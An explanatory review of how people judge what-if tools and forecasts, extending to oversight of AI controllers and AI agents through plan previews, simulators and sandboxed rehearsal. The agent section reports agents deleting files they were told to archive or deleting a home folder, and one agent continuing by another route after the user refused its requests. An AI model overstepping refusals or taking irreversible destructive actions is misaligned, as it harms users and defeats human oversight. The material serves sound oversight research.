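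Suppose all the plans are equally good, and each prediction is typically wrong by $100,000, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution around zero. If a person tries only one plan, its prediction will be right on average. But the best-looking of three plans will seem about $85,000 cheaper than it really is, the best of ten about $154,000, and the best of thirty about $204,000. Comparing more plans therefore leads to more disappointment, even though no single prediction is biased.

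The size of this effect depends on where the errors come from. If the model's demand figures are wrong, its predictions for every plan may be off in the same direction, and comparing more plans adds less to the bias. But a planner who judges the tool only by the chosen plan's predicted savings will usually overrate it.

### What involvement does

*Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* (Kahai, Solieri and Felo, 1998) reports a laboratory experiment on what makes people expect success from a decision aid. People expected more success when they took an active part in building the model and entering the data, when they were familiar with the model and the decision, and when the wording of the problem encouraged them to choose the best option.

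People with these higher expectations did not make better decisions, but they were more satisfied, in a better mood and had less desire to think further before deciding. They were also less inclined to create another model and more inclined to keep refining the one they had.

If a model leaves out something important, such as whether the mill operator has changed their mind, refining its other numbers won't help. The control room operator needs to question the model itself, but high expectations of what-if analysis seem to make people less likely to start again.

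The effect of wording is a little puzzling, because wording that leads people towards the right option should improve their decisions as well as give them good reason to expect success. One laboratory experiment may have failed to detect an improvement, so it is too strong to say that none of the extra confidence was justified.

### Does choosing cause the illusion?

Much larger experiments have since cast doubt on the lottery evidence. Klusowski, Small and Simmons, in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and registered their plans in advance. In most of the experiments, some people chose a lottery number or box and others received one at random. The following results are typical:

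| What people reported or did | Those who chose | Those who did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their chance of winning from 1 to 9 | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| Bet part of a $0.50 bonus on a number | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| Bet on a number when all had a 35% chance | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Bet on a number when the chances ran from 10% to 60% | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Estimated the chance that their box, one of three, held a prize | 35.6% | 32.1% |

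The fourth row is a check on the method. People bet more when choosing gave them real control by letting them pick a number with a better chance. So the bets could reflect a difference in confidence when there was a reason for one.

In the last row, people who chose do seem to have overestimated their chances slightly. Klusowski and colleagues suspected that some of them had favoured one box from the start. Suppose 30% of people think the middle box has a 50% chance of holding the prize and the other two have 25% each, while everyone else gives each box a one-in-three chance. If people choose, the 30% take the middle box, and the average estimate of winning is 38.3%. If they receive a box at random, the average is 33.3%. The averages differ by five percentage points even though choosing changed nobody's beliefs.

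The last two experiments tested this by asking some people for their estimates before they chose a box. Although the instructions said that all the boxes had the same chance, 33% of these people in one experiment and 26% in the other gave unequal estimates. People who had already chosen did not give their favourite box a higher chance than people who had not, so the belief that the boxes differed came before the choice.

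This weakens the reasoning behind Davis and Kottemann's hypothesis, but what-if analysis involves much more than choosing. Klusowski and colleagues tested only choice, and they say that active involvement, familiarity or competition might still cause an illusion of control. Kahai and colleagues studied active involvement and familiarity. The alternatives in a what-if tool also differ in quality, so a person who compares them may actually do better.

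The argument about prior beliefs also applies to decision aids. The managers may already have believed that computer analysis improves decisions, rather than coming to believe it by using the tool. Researchers could check this by asking people what they expect before they use the tool.

Researchers could also test people in pairs. One person would enter plans into the simulator while the other only watched the same screens, and both would then rate how much the tool had helped. If the person entering plans gave the higher rating, operating the simulator would be the likely cause. If the ratings were the same, the explanation would be what the screens showed or what people already believed.

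### Experiments that found no extra confidence

What-if tools do not always make people more confident. In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, Melone, McGuire and colleagues had people manage a company's liquid assets for 24 periods. Everyone could see graphs of how the assets had performed, and half could also choose to use a what-if tool. The researchers measured confidence in four ways at eight points during the task. In general, the groups did not differ significantly in performance or confidence.

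The exceptions were the best-performing and worst-performing quarters of the people with the tool, who were significantly more confident than the same quarters without it. An illusion of control would produce extra confidence among the worst performers, but the evidence is tentative because these groups came from sorting people by their results.

Melone and colleagues also found that rating scales exaggerated people's confidence more than questions about how often they would succeed did. Researchers who ask people to rate a tool's helpfulness may therefore find more overconfidence than those who ask, say, in how many of the next ten periods the tool will lower their costs. Researchers can also check the answer to the second question.

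A decision aid can improve results without making people much more confident. In *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, three-person teams played a business game over several weeks, with a decision aid in one section and without one in the other. The aided teams made significantly more effective decisions. They were slower at first, but the difference disappeared after the third week. They also reported more confidence and said they had looked at more alternatives, but neither difference was significant. Because all the aided teams were in the same section, some of the benefit could have come from other differences between the sections.

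### AI coding tools

A more recent experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found a wide gap between how much programmers thought AI had helped them and its measured effect on how long their work took. The 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI.

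The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. After the experiment, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

AI tools have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to their current effect. The mistaken estimate is more relevant here. The participants were experienced people doing their normal work, and their opinion barely changed after many tasks. Unlike Davis and Kottemann's managers, they had done enough tasks under both conditions to form a view. But no one can see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, and a task may feel quicker if it takes less effort.

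### People who underrate a good aid

People also sometimes underrate aids that help them. The operators at Warren Spring apparently made more money with a temperature forecast that they saw little use in. Similarly, Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues (2004), in *DSS effectiveness in marketing resource allocation decisions*, found that using a decision aid to divide up marketing resources did not necessarily make people think better of their decisions or of how they had reached them. Expert judges, who stood in for senior managers, also had trouble telling how good the decisions were.

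Lilien and colleagues conclude that managers may benefit substantially more from a good decision aid than they realize. They suggest that designers explain the recommendations, support alternative ones, and show people the likely results of different options.

The last suggestion amounts to what-if analysis. It could help people see the value of a good model, but it could also convince them that a bad model is valuable, because predicted results make an aid more persuasive whether or not they are right. To keep people from underrating good models or overrating bad ones, designers also have to show them what actually happened, preferably next to an estimate of how they would have done without the aid.

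Some people never find out whether an aid is good because they don't look at it. In *Do people willfully ignore decision support?*, Momsen, Bachler and colleagues asked participants, mostly students, to choose which of ten customer orders a machine should produce. Each order had a size, a revenue and a rejection cost, and the machine could make 100 units. Participants could click once to see a free recommendation, which was the best possible selection and worth €5.60 to anyone who followed it.

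Of the 203 people who could open the recommendation before their first decision, 55 did not. Those 55 earned an average of €2.96, against €4.99 for those who opened it. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because people who open a recommendation may be better at the task or try harder. A fairer comparison is between all 203 people, who averaged about €4.44, and a second group, who had to make their first decision without a recommendation and averaged €3.09. Offering the recommendation therefore raised average earnings by about €1.35, even though more than a quarter of the people did not open it.

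The second group could then open the recommendation and revise their choice. This time only 33 of 218 left it closed. Those 33 earned an average of €2.07 from their final decisions, so having already found a good answer can't be why they ignored it.

Momsen and colleagues found no sign that people leave an aid closed to avoid learning that they were wrong. If anything, people were more willing to look at it once they had committed themselves.

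Another experiment did produce evidence that people avoid advice that could tempt them to be selfish. The choice of orders also affected a second person's earnings, and one recommendation served the decision-maker while another served the second person. When the self-serving recommendation was hidden, 44 of 119 people did not open it. They earned €2.31 on average and left the other person €1.94. Those who opened it earned €4.19 and left the other person €0.99.

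Momsen and colleagues suggest that people may keep such advice closed to hold themselves to a fairer choice, although they also discuss other explanations. Restraint can't be the only reason, because 74 of 150 people also left the hidden recommendation closed when it served the other person. A plant operator could face a similar conflict if one forecast shows how to meet the shift's production target and another shows what problems that would leave for the next shift.

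## Forecasting a process run by an AI controller

When an AI controller runs the plant, the person supervising it no longer gives the orders, so a forecast of the plant has to include what the controller will do next. Suppose a controller runs the tank by the rule the operator followed with the correct predictor, ordering half the predicted shortfall each minute. At minute 0 it orders 5 degrees. The supervisor's display could assume that the controller will keep ordering 5 degrees a minute, or it could work out how the controller will back off as heat builds up:

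| Minute | Forecast with the order fixed at 5 | Forecast with the controller's reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 8.75 |
| 7 | 20 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 25 | 9.7 |

The right-hand column is a closed-loop forecast. A supervisor who believed the other one would switch off a controller that was working well.

To make a closed-loop forecast, the computer runs a copy of the controller together with a model of the plant. It gives the copy the present readings, feeds the resulting order into the plant model, gives the copy the new readings, and so on:

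x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where u(t) = π(x(t))

Here x is the plant's state, including any orders still on their way, f is the plant model, and π is the controller. A forecast with fixed settings replaces the second equation with u(t) = u(0).

### Controllers that compute a plan

Some controllers already do most of this calculation. Refineries and petrochemical plants widely use model predictive control (MPC). According to Cybernetica's *Model Predictive Control*, an MPC controller uses a model of the process to find the best sequence of future control actions, and repeats the calculation at regular intervals.

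A small version for the tank plans two orders at a time. At minute 0 it chooses them to make this total as small as possible:

(10 − T(4))² + (10 − T(5))² + u(0)² + u(1)²

The first two terms penalise missing the target, and the last two penalise large orders. Since T(4) = u(0) and T(5) = u(0) + u(1), the best plan is to order 6 degrees and then 2, which takes the tank to 6 degrees at minute 4 and 8 at minute 5. The controller has to compute those temperatures to choose the plan, so a display can show them with almost no extra computation.

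However, the plan doesn't exactly forecast what the controller will do, because the controller sends only the first order and then plans again. At minute 1 it has 4 degrees left to make up, and its new plan starts with an order of 2.4 instead of 2. The tank therefore reaches 8.4 degrees at minute 5, even though nothing went wrong. A closed-loop forecast would include this replanning.

Products differ in how much of the controller's plan they show. On a forum for users of Emerson's control systems, an engineer asked whether MPC Operate Pro could display the control horizon, hoping to see the controller's future moves before turning it on in a real plant. MPC Operate Pro displayed the predicted result but not the moves. Another Emerson product showed both, although its planned moves covered only part of the predicted period.

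Operators also need more than a display of the numbers. Suppose an MPC controller in a refinery has 40 input variables, which it adjusts or takes into account, and 60 variables to keep under control, giving 2,400 possible links between an input and an output. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) found that operators of such controllers had to work from tables of numbers spread over several screens, which did not effectively support monitoring or diagnosis. The researchers designed a graphical display instead.

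Google's data-centre cooling system also used forecasts to choose its actions. In the 2016 version, some neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, while others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would keep both within limits. Operators carried out the recommendations themselves. From 2018 the system adjusted the cooling directly, and operators could take back control. Such a system could show operators the predictions it already makes, though they may also care about things its designers had no reason to predict.

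### Controllers that learn a policy

A learned controller may have no plan. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good results. It ends up with a policy, a rule that turns the current readings into an action. In 2022, a controller trained this way ran a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. Such a policy can choose a good valve setting without computing the column's state an hour later.

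*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes model-based from model-free controllers. A model-based controller predicts the state that each action would lead to and searches through the possibilities, so people can inspect the predicted states. A model-free controller computes a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value.

That value estimates the total reward to come, but *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that it compresses all the expected events into a single number. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that in general nobody can recover the events from it. In their example, a controller can take either of two routes, and the best total reward is 2 on both. The starting position is worth 2 either way, so its value doesn't show which route the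 controller will take.

One method trains the program to estimate, alongside each value, how often the controller will reach each later situation, giving less weight to visits further in the future. If the program stores its values in a table, multiplying these expected visits by the rewards and adding the results is guaranteed to give the original value. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep neural networks, although the method also worked on them in tests. The estimates show which situations to expect but not when, and an operator needs to know both. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) restores the timing by setting out expected outcomes step by step.

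### The argument for a closed-loop display

Giving supervisors a closed-loop forecast could help them prevent a controller's mistakes, if five things are true:

1. Engineers can model the controller's behaviour.
2. The forecast does not share the controller's errors.
3. The forecast arrives early enough for the supervisor to act.
4. The supervisor has an alternative to try.
5. The supervisor can tell when the forecast is wrong.

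The proof by Yau and colleagues only rules out predicting the future from a learned controller's values. Engineers can still model the controller by copying its policy, without understanding it, and running the copy on a simulated plant. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *TalkToAgent* with a learned controller for four connected water tanks. In this respect a learned controller is easier to forecast than a human operator, because engineers cannot copy the operator.

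Kim and colleagues had a simulation of the whole plant. They acknowledge that one may not be available in practice, though many plants do have one. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller for JSR, also sells a simulator that runs alongside the plant. The company's *HMI of Mirror Plant for Facilitating Forecast of Plant Operation* describes how the simulator shows near-future conditions on the operators' normal screens. To forecast a plant under AI control, such a simulator would also need a copy of the controller and a forecast of everything the controller responds to, which for data-centre cooling might include the weather and the computing load.

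### A forecast that repeats the controller's mistake

Suppose the tank's controller uses a model that counts only half of the heater's true effect, the same fault that misled the operator earlier. If the supervisor's display shows the controller's own forecast, at minute 0 it will show the temperature rising to 7.6 degrees at minute 8 and levelling off at 10. The tank will actually be at 14 degrees at minute 8. The controller's plan looks sensible on the display because the controller used the same faulty model to make the plan and to forecast its results.

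*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) describes prediction errors in a controller that played a strategy game by searching through predicted states. The controller's learned model sometimes predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the game did not allow. The controller also failed to recognise a state in which it had already lost, so it ranked a losing line of play too highly. A display of that predicted future would have made a bad move look good to a player.

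The best remedy is to run a copy of the controller, mistakes included, on a separate model of the plant. At minute 0, a separate model with the correct heater effect would show the tank's peak of 14 degrees. The display could also draw the controller's own forecast beside this one. From the gap between 7.6 and 14, the supervisor would see that the two models disagree, but not which is right.

Yau and colleagues use the card game blackjack to illustrate the value of having both a simulation and a training record. Their badly trained program overestimated its risk of going over 21, so it stopped taking cards too early. The simulation showed what would happen when the program took another card, and the training record showed what it had learned to expect. A supervisor mainly needs the simulation, but an engineer trying to find the fault would also want the record.

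Two separate models can still make the same error if engineers built both from the same plant data or if both take their starting values from the same faulty thermometer. Their independence is therefore a matter of degree, and designers have to check where each model's data comes from.

### Time to step in

A supervisor needs to see further ahead than an operator who is steering. Suppose the tank with the faulty controller must stay below 12 degrees. The controller's orders at minutes 0, 1 and 2 add up to 11.56 degrees, and its order at minute 3 would bring the total to 13.67, so the supervisor must take over before that order, while the thermometer still reads 0. If reading the display and deciding takes two minutes, the warning has to come at minute 1, six minutes before the tank passes 12 degrees. A prediction span of three minutes was enough for the operator who gave every order, but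 is far too short here.

Chemical plants often change slowly enough for a person to act on a forecast. The *MPC-ControLAB 2 Users Guide* describes training software that plots the last 60 minutes of a process next to a prediction of the next 30. People have much less time to act in faster systems. Where a dangerous change can develop in seconds, an automatic limit has to act first, and the forecast can only help the person decide what to do afterwards.

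The French electricity grid operator RTE runs competitions in which learned controllers keep a simulated grid working. In 2021, the scoring also rewarded controllers for raising an alarm before a failure they could not prevent. But the alarms went to an imaginary operator, so the competition did not show whether a real one would have had enough time to find a remedy.

### Something else to try

Even an early and accurate warning is of little use to a supervisor who doesn't know how to improve on the controller's actions. Hebert (2012), in *Under the Hood with MPC*, warns that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations and that operators still need to know the process. Operators can lose their feel for moving the valves by hand, which they must do when the controller is out of action.

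Operators often switch the controller off when they don't understand its behaviour. The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* lists several possible reasons for the behaviour. The controller may be right, in which case switching it off sacrifices good control and the operators need training. Its priorities may be out of date, in which case changing them would be enough. Its model may also be wrong or incomplete.

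A supervisor can test a different target, a tighter limit on one variable, or a short manual correction after which the controller takes over again, without inventing a complete set of valve movements. For a manual correction, the what-if simulator has to include how the controller responds once it takes over again. Suppose the supervisor of the tank with the correct controller wants to order 10 degrees instead of 5 at minute 0 and then hand back control. If the simulator keeps the controller's original later orders, it shows 14.7 degrees at minute 8. The controller would actually account for the heat already on its way and order nothing more, so the tank would be at 10 degrees from minute 4.

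Kim and colleagues built this kind of simulator for their four tanks. Two pumps feed the tanks, and a learned controller adjusts the pumps every 20 seconds to hold the two lower tanks at their target levels. A user can ask in ordinary language what would happen if one pump were held at 2.5 volts, if the controller behaved more conservatively, or if a simple on-off controller replaced it. A language model translates the question into a simulation that temporarily overrides the learned controller, for 200 seconds in their examples.

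One question was about the level in a lower tank, which first moved away from its new target after the target changed. In the simulation, doing the opposite fixed the problem in that tank but made a similar one worse in the other, and overall control suffered. Because the tanks are coupled, controlling both required the initial movement in the wrong direction. A supervisor might well intervene at that point, since the movement looks like a mistake.

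Requests in ordinary language can also mislead. Kim and colleagues make behaviour more conservative by smoothing the sequence of actions:

new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

With α = 0.3, the action changes only gradually. Without smoothing, the tank's controller orders 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63 degrees. If the smoothed sequence also starts at 5, it continues with 4.25, 3.35 and 2.53, and the tank overheats to 15.1 degrees at minute 7. A supervisor who asked for a "conservative" controller would probably have expected less heating, but the simulation would show the overshoot before it happened.

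The language model chose the right type of analysis for about 97% of 90 test questions. But only Kim and colleagues judged the explanations, and no operators took part, so nobody knows whether the simulator helps people decide when to intervene.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, had earlier proposed simulating a learned policy beside the course of action a user suggests, with the user's course gradually returning to the learned one. They asked 82 people to choose between ready-made explanations of a simple navigation game. People tended to prefer explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of a single action. This was a test of what people like to read, and what-if tools have a poor record of earning approval only when they help. There is not much other work to go on, since *A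 Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only six works that compare a controller's course with an alternative.

### Spotting a bad forecast

People have mostly followed an aid's bad advice when they knew too little to check it, and an AI controller can leave its supervisor with little practice at predicting the plant. Errors are easier to catch when the forecast breaks a rule everyone knows. The strategy-game team wrote a script that searched all the predicted states from six lost games for bases that gained health. A plant's computer could similarly reject any forecast in which a tank fills with no flow into it. Such checks can't catch a forecast that is wrong but physically possible, like the tank levelling off at 10 degrees.

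People forecasting a process run by an AI controller may need a method as well as a display. Dodge and colleagues adapted a debriefing procedure from the US Army. The reviewer says what should happen in the next few rounds of a game, watches the rounds, explains what happened and why, and then sees the AI program's explanation. In their studies, people used this procedure with the program's predicted states to show that some of its predictions were false.

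Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) then tested the procedure in a controlled experiment, reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. Both groups could see the program's full reasoning, including its predicted states, but people who also followed the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. Participants were reviewing a recorded game and could take their time, so the procedure would suit a review at the end of a shift better than a decision that has to be made in two minutes.

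In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) found a large benefit from showing people what a learned controller expected. Their 70 participants watched videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee because someone had moved, removed or blocked an object. All of them saw four snapshots of each attempt. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of the scene in which the robot would have taken the right action.

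| What had changed | Correct diagnoses with the pictures | Correct diagnoses without them |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The differences are too large and consistent to be due to chance, and people with the pictures took no longer than people without them. However, the pictures made the task close to spotting differences between two scenes. They showed what the robot needed at that moment but not where its actions would lead. Singh and colleagues had also trained the robots to be unusually inflexible, so that a single change would make them fail.

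People who saw the pictures also reported more trust, even though everyone had just watched the robot fail four times. That may be reasonable if they meant trust in the error report, which had helped them. But if they meant the robot, the explanation had increased their trust in a controller that couldn't cope with change.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment that tested how well 124 people understood a program that played a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing the types of reward the program predicted, some saw maps of the parts of the game that most influenced it, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the program significantly better than those who saw neither.

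No one in these experiments was in charge of a running process. There appears to be no published experiment in which people supervised a live learned controller using a closed-loop forecast and decided when to overrule it. The closest evidence still comes from older work on predictor displays, where people gave the commands themselves.

### When the controller changes

Companies retrain learned controllers as the plant or their goals change, and a forecast tuned to the old policy can then suddenly become inaccurate. The risk is greatest when engineers built the forecast from records of the plant and controller working together. In the tank's records, the remaining gap to the target would halve every minute once the heat starts to arrive. If the retrained controller orders the whole change at once, the old forecast shows 5 degrees at minute 4 when the new controller is aiming for 10.

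Keeping the plant model separate from the controller makes this easy to fix, since the engineers only have to replace the old copy of the policy with the new one. But the new policy may take the plant into conditions where nobody has checked the model. The old controller never ordered more than 5 degrees in a minute, so nobody had reason to find out that the heater can deliver no more than 8. The updated forecast shows the tank at 10 degrees at minute 4, but the tank reaches only 8.

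Retraining also makes the supervisor's experience out of date. If a company retrains its controller every month and the plant has four serious upsets a year, at least eight of the year's twelve versions will be replaced before a supervisor can see how they handle one.

Engineers can partly make up for this by running each new version of the controller through simulations of past upsets before deploying it. They could show operators the old and new responses side by side, starting with the upsets where the two differ most. They should also record the forecast's accuracy separately for each version, because a display that was reliable for two years with the old controller may be less reliable with the new one.

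## Previews and rehearsals of what an AI agent will do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through software tools. Someone asks for a result, and the model picks a tool, such as a file editor, a web browser or a payment service, reads the output and picks the next tool. Overseeing an agent is supervisory control, but a predicted curve doesn't help because the agent's next action is a discrete step, such as opening a file, deleting one or sending an email.

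Designers have tried three other aids. The agent can write a plan for the person to approve or change. A simulator can estimate the result of a proposed action before the agent takes it. The agent can also rehearse the whole job in an isolated copy of its environment, where the person can inspect the outcome before the real one changes.

### Clearing out old files

Suppose someone asks an agent to clear old files out of a project folder. The agent plans to find every file unchanged for a year, run the project's cleanup script on those files, and report how much space this freed.

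The plan sounds fine, but the script also deletes the project's instructions, which are new. One of the old files is a price list that a billing program reads once a month. The folder also contains a shortcut to a shared drive, and the agent will follow it and delete old files there too.

| What would go wrong | Plan | Simulated result | Rehearsal on a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script deletes the instructions | Not shown | Shown if the simulator accounts for everything in the script | Shown |
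| The billing program still needs the price list | Not shown | Lists the file, but not its use | Lists the file, but not its use |
| The agent deletes files on the shared drive | Not shown | Shown if the simulator includes the shortcut | Shown if the copy includes the shared drive |
| A colleague starts using an old file after the preview | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The plan shows most clearly how the agent defines "old". Someone who wanted to keep files they had recently opened but not changed could correct the plan at once. With a rehearsal, they would have to work out that definition from a long list of deletions.

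Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files for their paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder. Of the reports of harm that gave enough detail, 40% involved a permanent loss. People are more likely to report a disaster than a routine success, so these figures don't show how often agents cause harm.

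### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell when to trust an agent's plan. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. Each person supervised an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. For each task, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers judged three of the initial plans perfect and three flawed.

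There were four groups of about 60 people. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both and the last could do neither. The 63 people in the last group show most clearly how people judge a plan they can only read. The shares who trusted each plan follow from the trust scores in the paper:

| Task | Plan quality, from 1 to 5 | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
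|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. These figures support the conclusion by He and colleagues that people can place undeserved trust in plausible plans.

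The study's own measure of misplaced trust is less convincing, because it treats trust as justified only when the plan is perfect. It counts trust in the credit card plan as misplaced, although the result was usually correct, and trust in the Japan plan as justified, although that task nearly always failed. The Japan plan was sound, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have foreseen by reading the plan.

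Across all four groups, 235 of the 717 tasks with a perfect plan still ended in a wrong result. Most of these were probably the Japan trip task, judging by the success rates.

Letting people edit the plan raised the success rate on a currency task and lowered it on an alarm task. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it missed one of them. Between 10% and 13% of the people who could edit this plan got a correct result, compared with none of the others. The alarm plan needed no changes, and its success rate was 75% to 82% when people could edit it and 89% to 95% when they could not.

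Checking each action raised the success rate on the Japan trip task from 3–6% to 22–23%. Across all six tasks, the groups did not differ reliably in how often they got a correct result.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how often current agents fail. The result about trust may apply better to them, because a newer model can probably write a flawed plan that is at least as convincing.

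People have similar trouble judging work that an agent has already finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three people noticed.

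The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised the problem in 9 of 23 wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 when shown a short text linked to the evidence, and 15 of 23 when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable.

Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. It still counts against plan previews, which, like the flowchart, show a sensible series of steps. A guessed price is easier to notice in a list of assumptions than in a series of steps.

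Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around the requirements and assumptions. In the third study, 12 people found errors faster with it than with the old display, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy hardly changed, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer with the new display, which resembles the illusion of control in what-if analysis.

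### Approvals that people stop reading

Many agents ask for permission before individual actions, and a single session can involve hundreds. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read these requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample was small, but Zhong and colleagues found the same habit on a larger scale, with automatic approval playing a part in 80 of their 290 reports.

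Careful reading doesn't always help either, because the request typically shows a command but not its effect. In the file example, the user would see the name of the cleanup script but not the list of files it deletes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews the designs in use and finds that the most informative previews, such as a marked-up view of changes to a file, appear with the rarest kinds of request, while everyday requests show a single line of raw command text.

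*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing people whether they could recover from an action, with stronger warnings when they could not. It also cautions that people may keep approving actions out of habit or fatigue. A company that stops asking about an action because users always approve it may therefore be wrong to assume that they trust the agent with it.

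One practitioner in the same study refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent carried on by another route. A preview of one action doesn't show what the agent will try if the person refuses it.

A limit can work better than a preview here, because nobody has to foresee the particular mistake. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that let people set boundaries, such as allowing email only to company addresses. People using it gave limited permissions 46% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the comparison system. In the file example, a rule against touching anything outside the project folder would protect the shared drive even if nobody knew about the shortcut.

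### Simulating a tool's reply

ToolEmu, released in 2023, used a language model to simulate an agent's tools. When the agent tried to delete a file or make a payment, the model generated a plausible response. Researchers could then look for dangerous behaviour without building every tool or risking real damage. But these responses aren't based on the actual contents of a particular folder, so a simulated cleanup might appear to succeed and show none of the problems in the table.

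Some newer tests constrain the simulated environment much more tightly. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a language model still simulates the environment, but the test's designers specify in advance what each action does and returns. This makes the replies consistent, but it is little use for previewing a job in an unfamiliar folder, because someone must already know what every action will do.

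Other developers have given the simulator to the agent itself. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), the agent tries its tool calls on a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond, and revises its plan before acting. *R-WoM* (2025) uses a world model to look several steps ahead, because many actions on a computer are hard or impossible to undo. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes such a model as an intermediary that uses fewer resources, is easier to control, and lets the agent ask what a command would return.

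These agents face the same search problem as a human scheduler with a what-if simulator. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), looking a short way ahead takes little computation but can miss later consequences, while the computation needed for a deeper search grows exponentially. Having a simulator also doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that could choose to simulate an action before taking it, and reported that they failed to use this option effectively.

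A wrong reply from a simulated tool can be hard to spot. Engineers can check a tank model against the laws of physics, but no such laws determine whether a website will accept a booking or whether a script will delete a file it should keep. If the same language model proposes an action and predicts its result, one misunderstanding can make both wrong, as happened when the tank's controller and display shared a faulty model.

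### Running the job on a copy

When an agent works on files, the computer can let it act and hold back the changes, so it doesn't need to predict them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the original files stay as they were until the user reviews and accepts the changes. The agent also gets a list of what each command changed, and can return to an earlier state.

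YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a cleanup script also deleted the project's instructions. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8.

In the other three, the agent treated the damage as part of the task. For example, one script copied the source code to a new location and then deleted the original. The changes were still on hold, so a user could have rejected them.

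The tests involved no users, so they don't show how many would have done this. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, while a real job might produce hundreds of changes to review.

On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced average interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4, with about the same success rate. People may read one final list more carefully than a long series of requests, but that needs testing too.

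Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people check an agent's work when nothing seems wrong. Thirty-six people supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

People failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The overall failure rate depends on which defects the researchers planted, since the share that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The high confidence is more worrying than the failure rate, because people who trust defective code may not know when to check it again.

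Much like a passed check, a rehearsal that ends without an error covers only what was run. If an agent rehearses deleting a price list in a copy of the folder, everything there will seem to work until someone runs the billing program that needs the list.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure. They fixed 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the obvious failure and the hidden defect. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the real drop may be much smaller.

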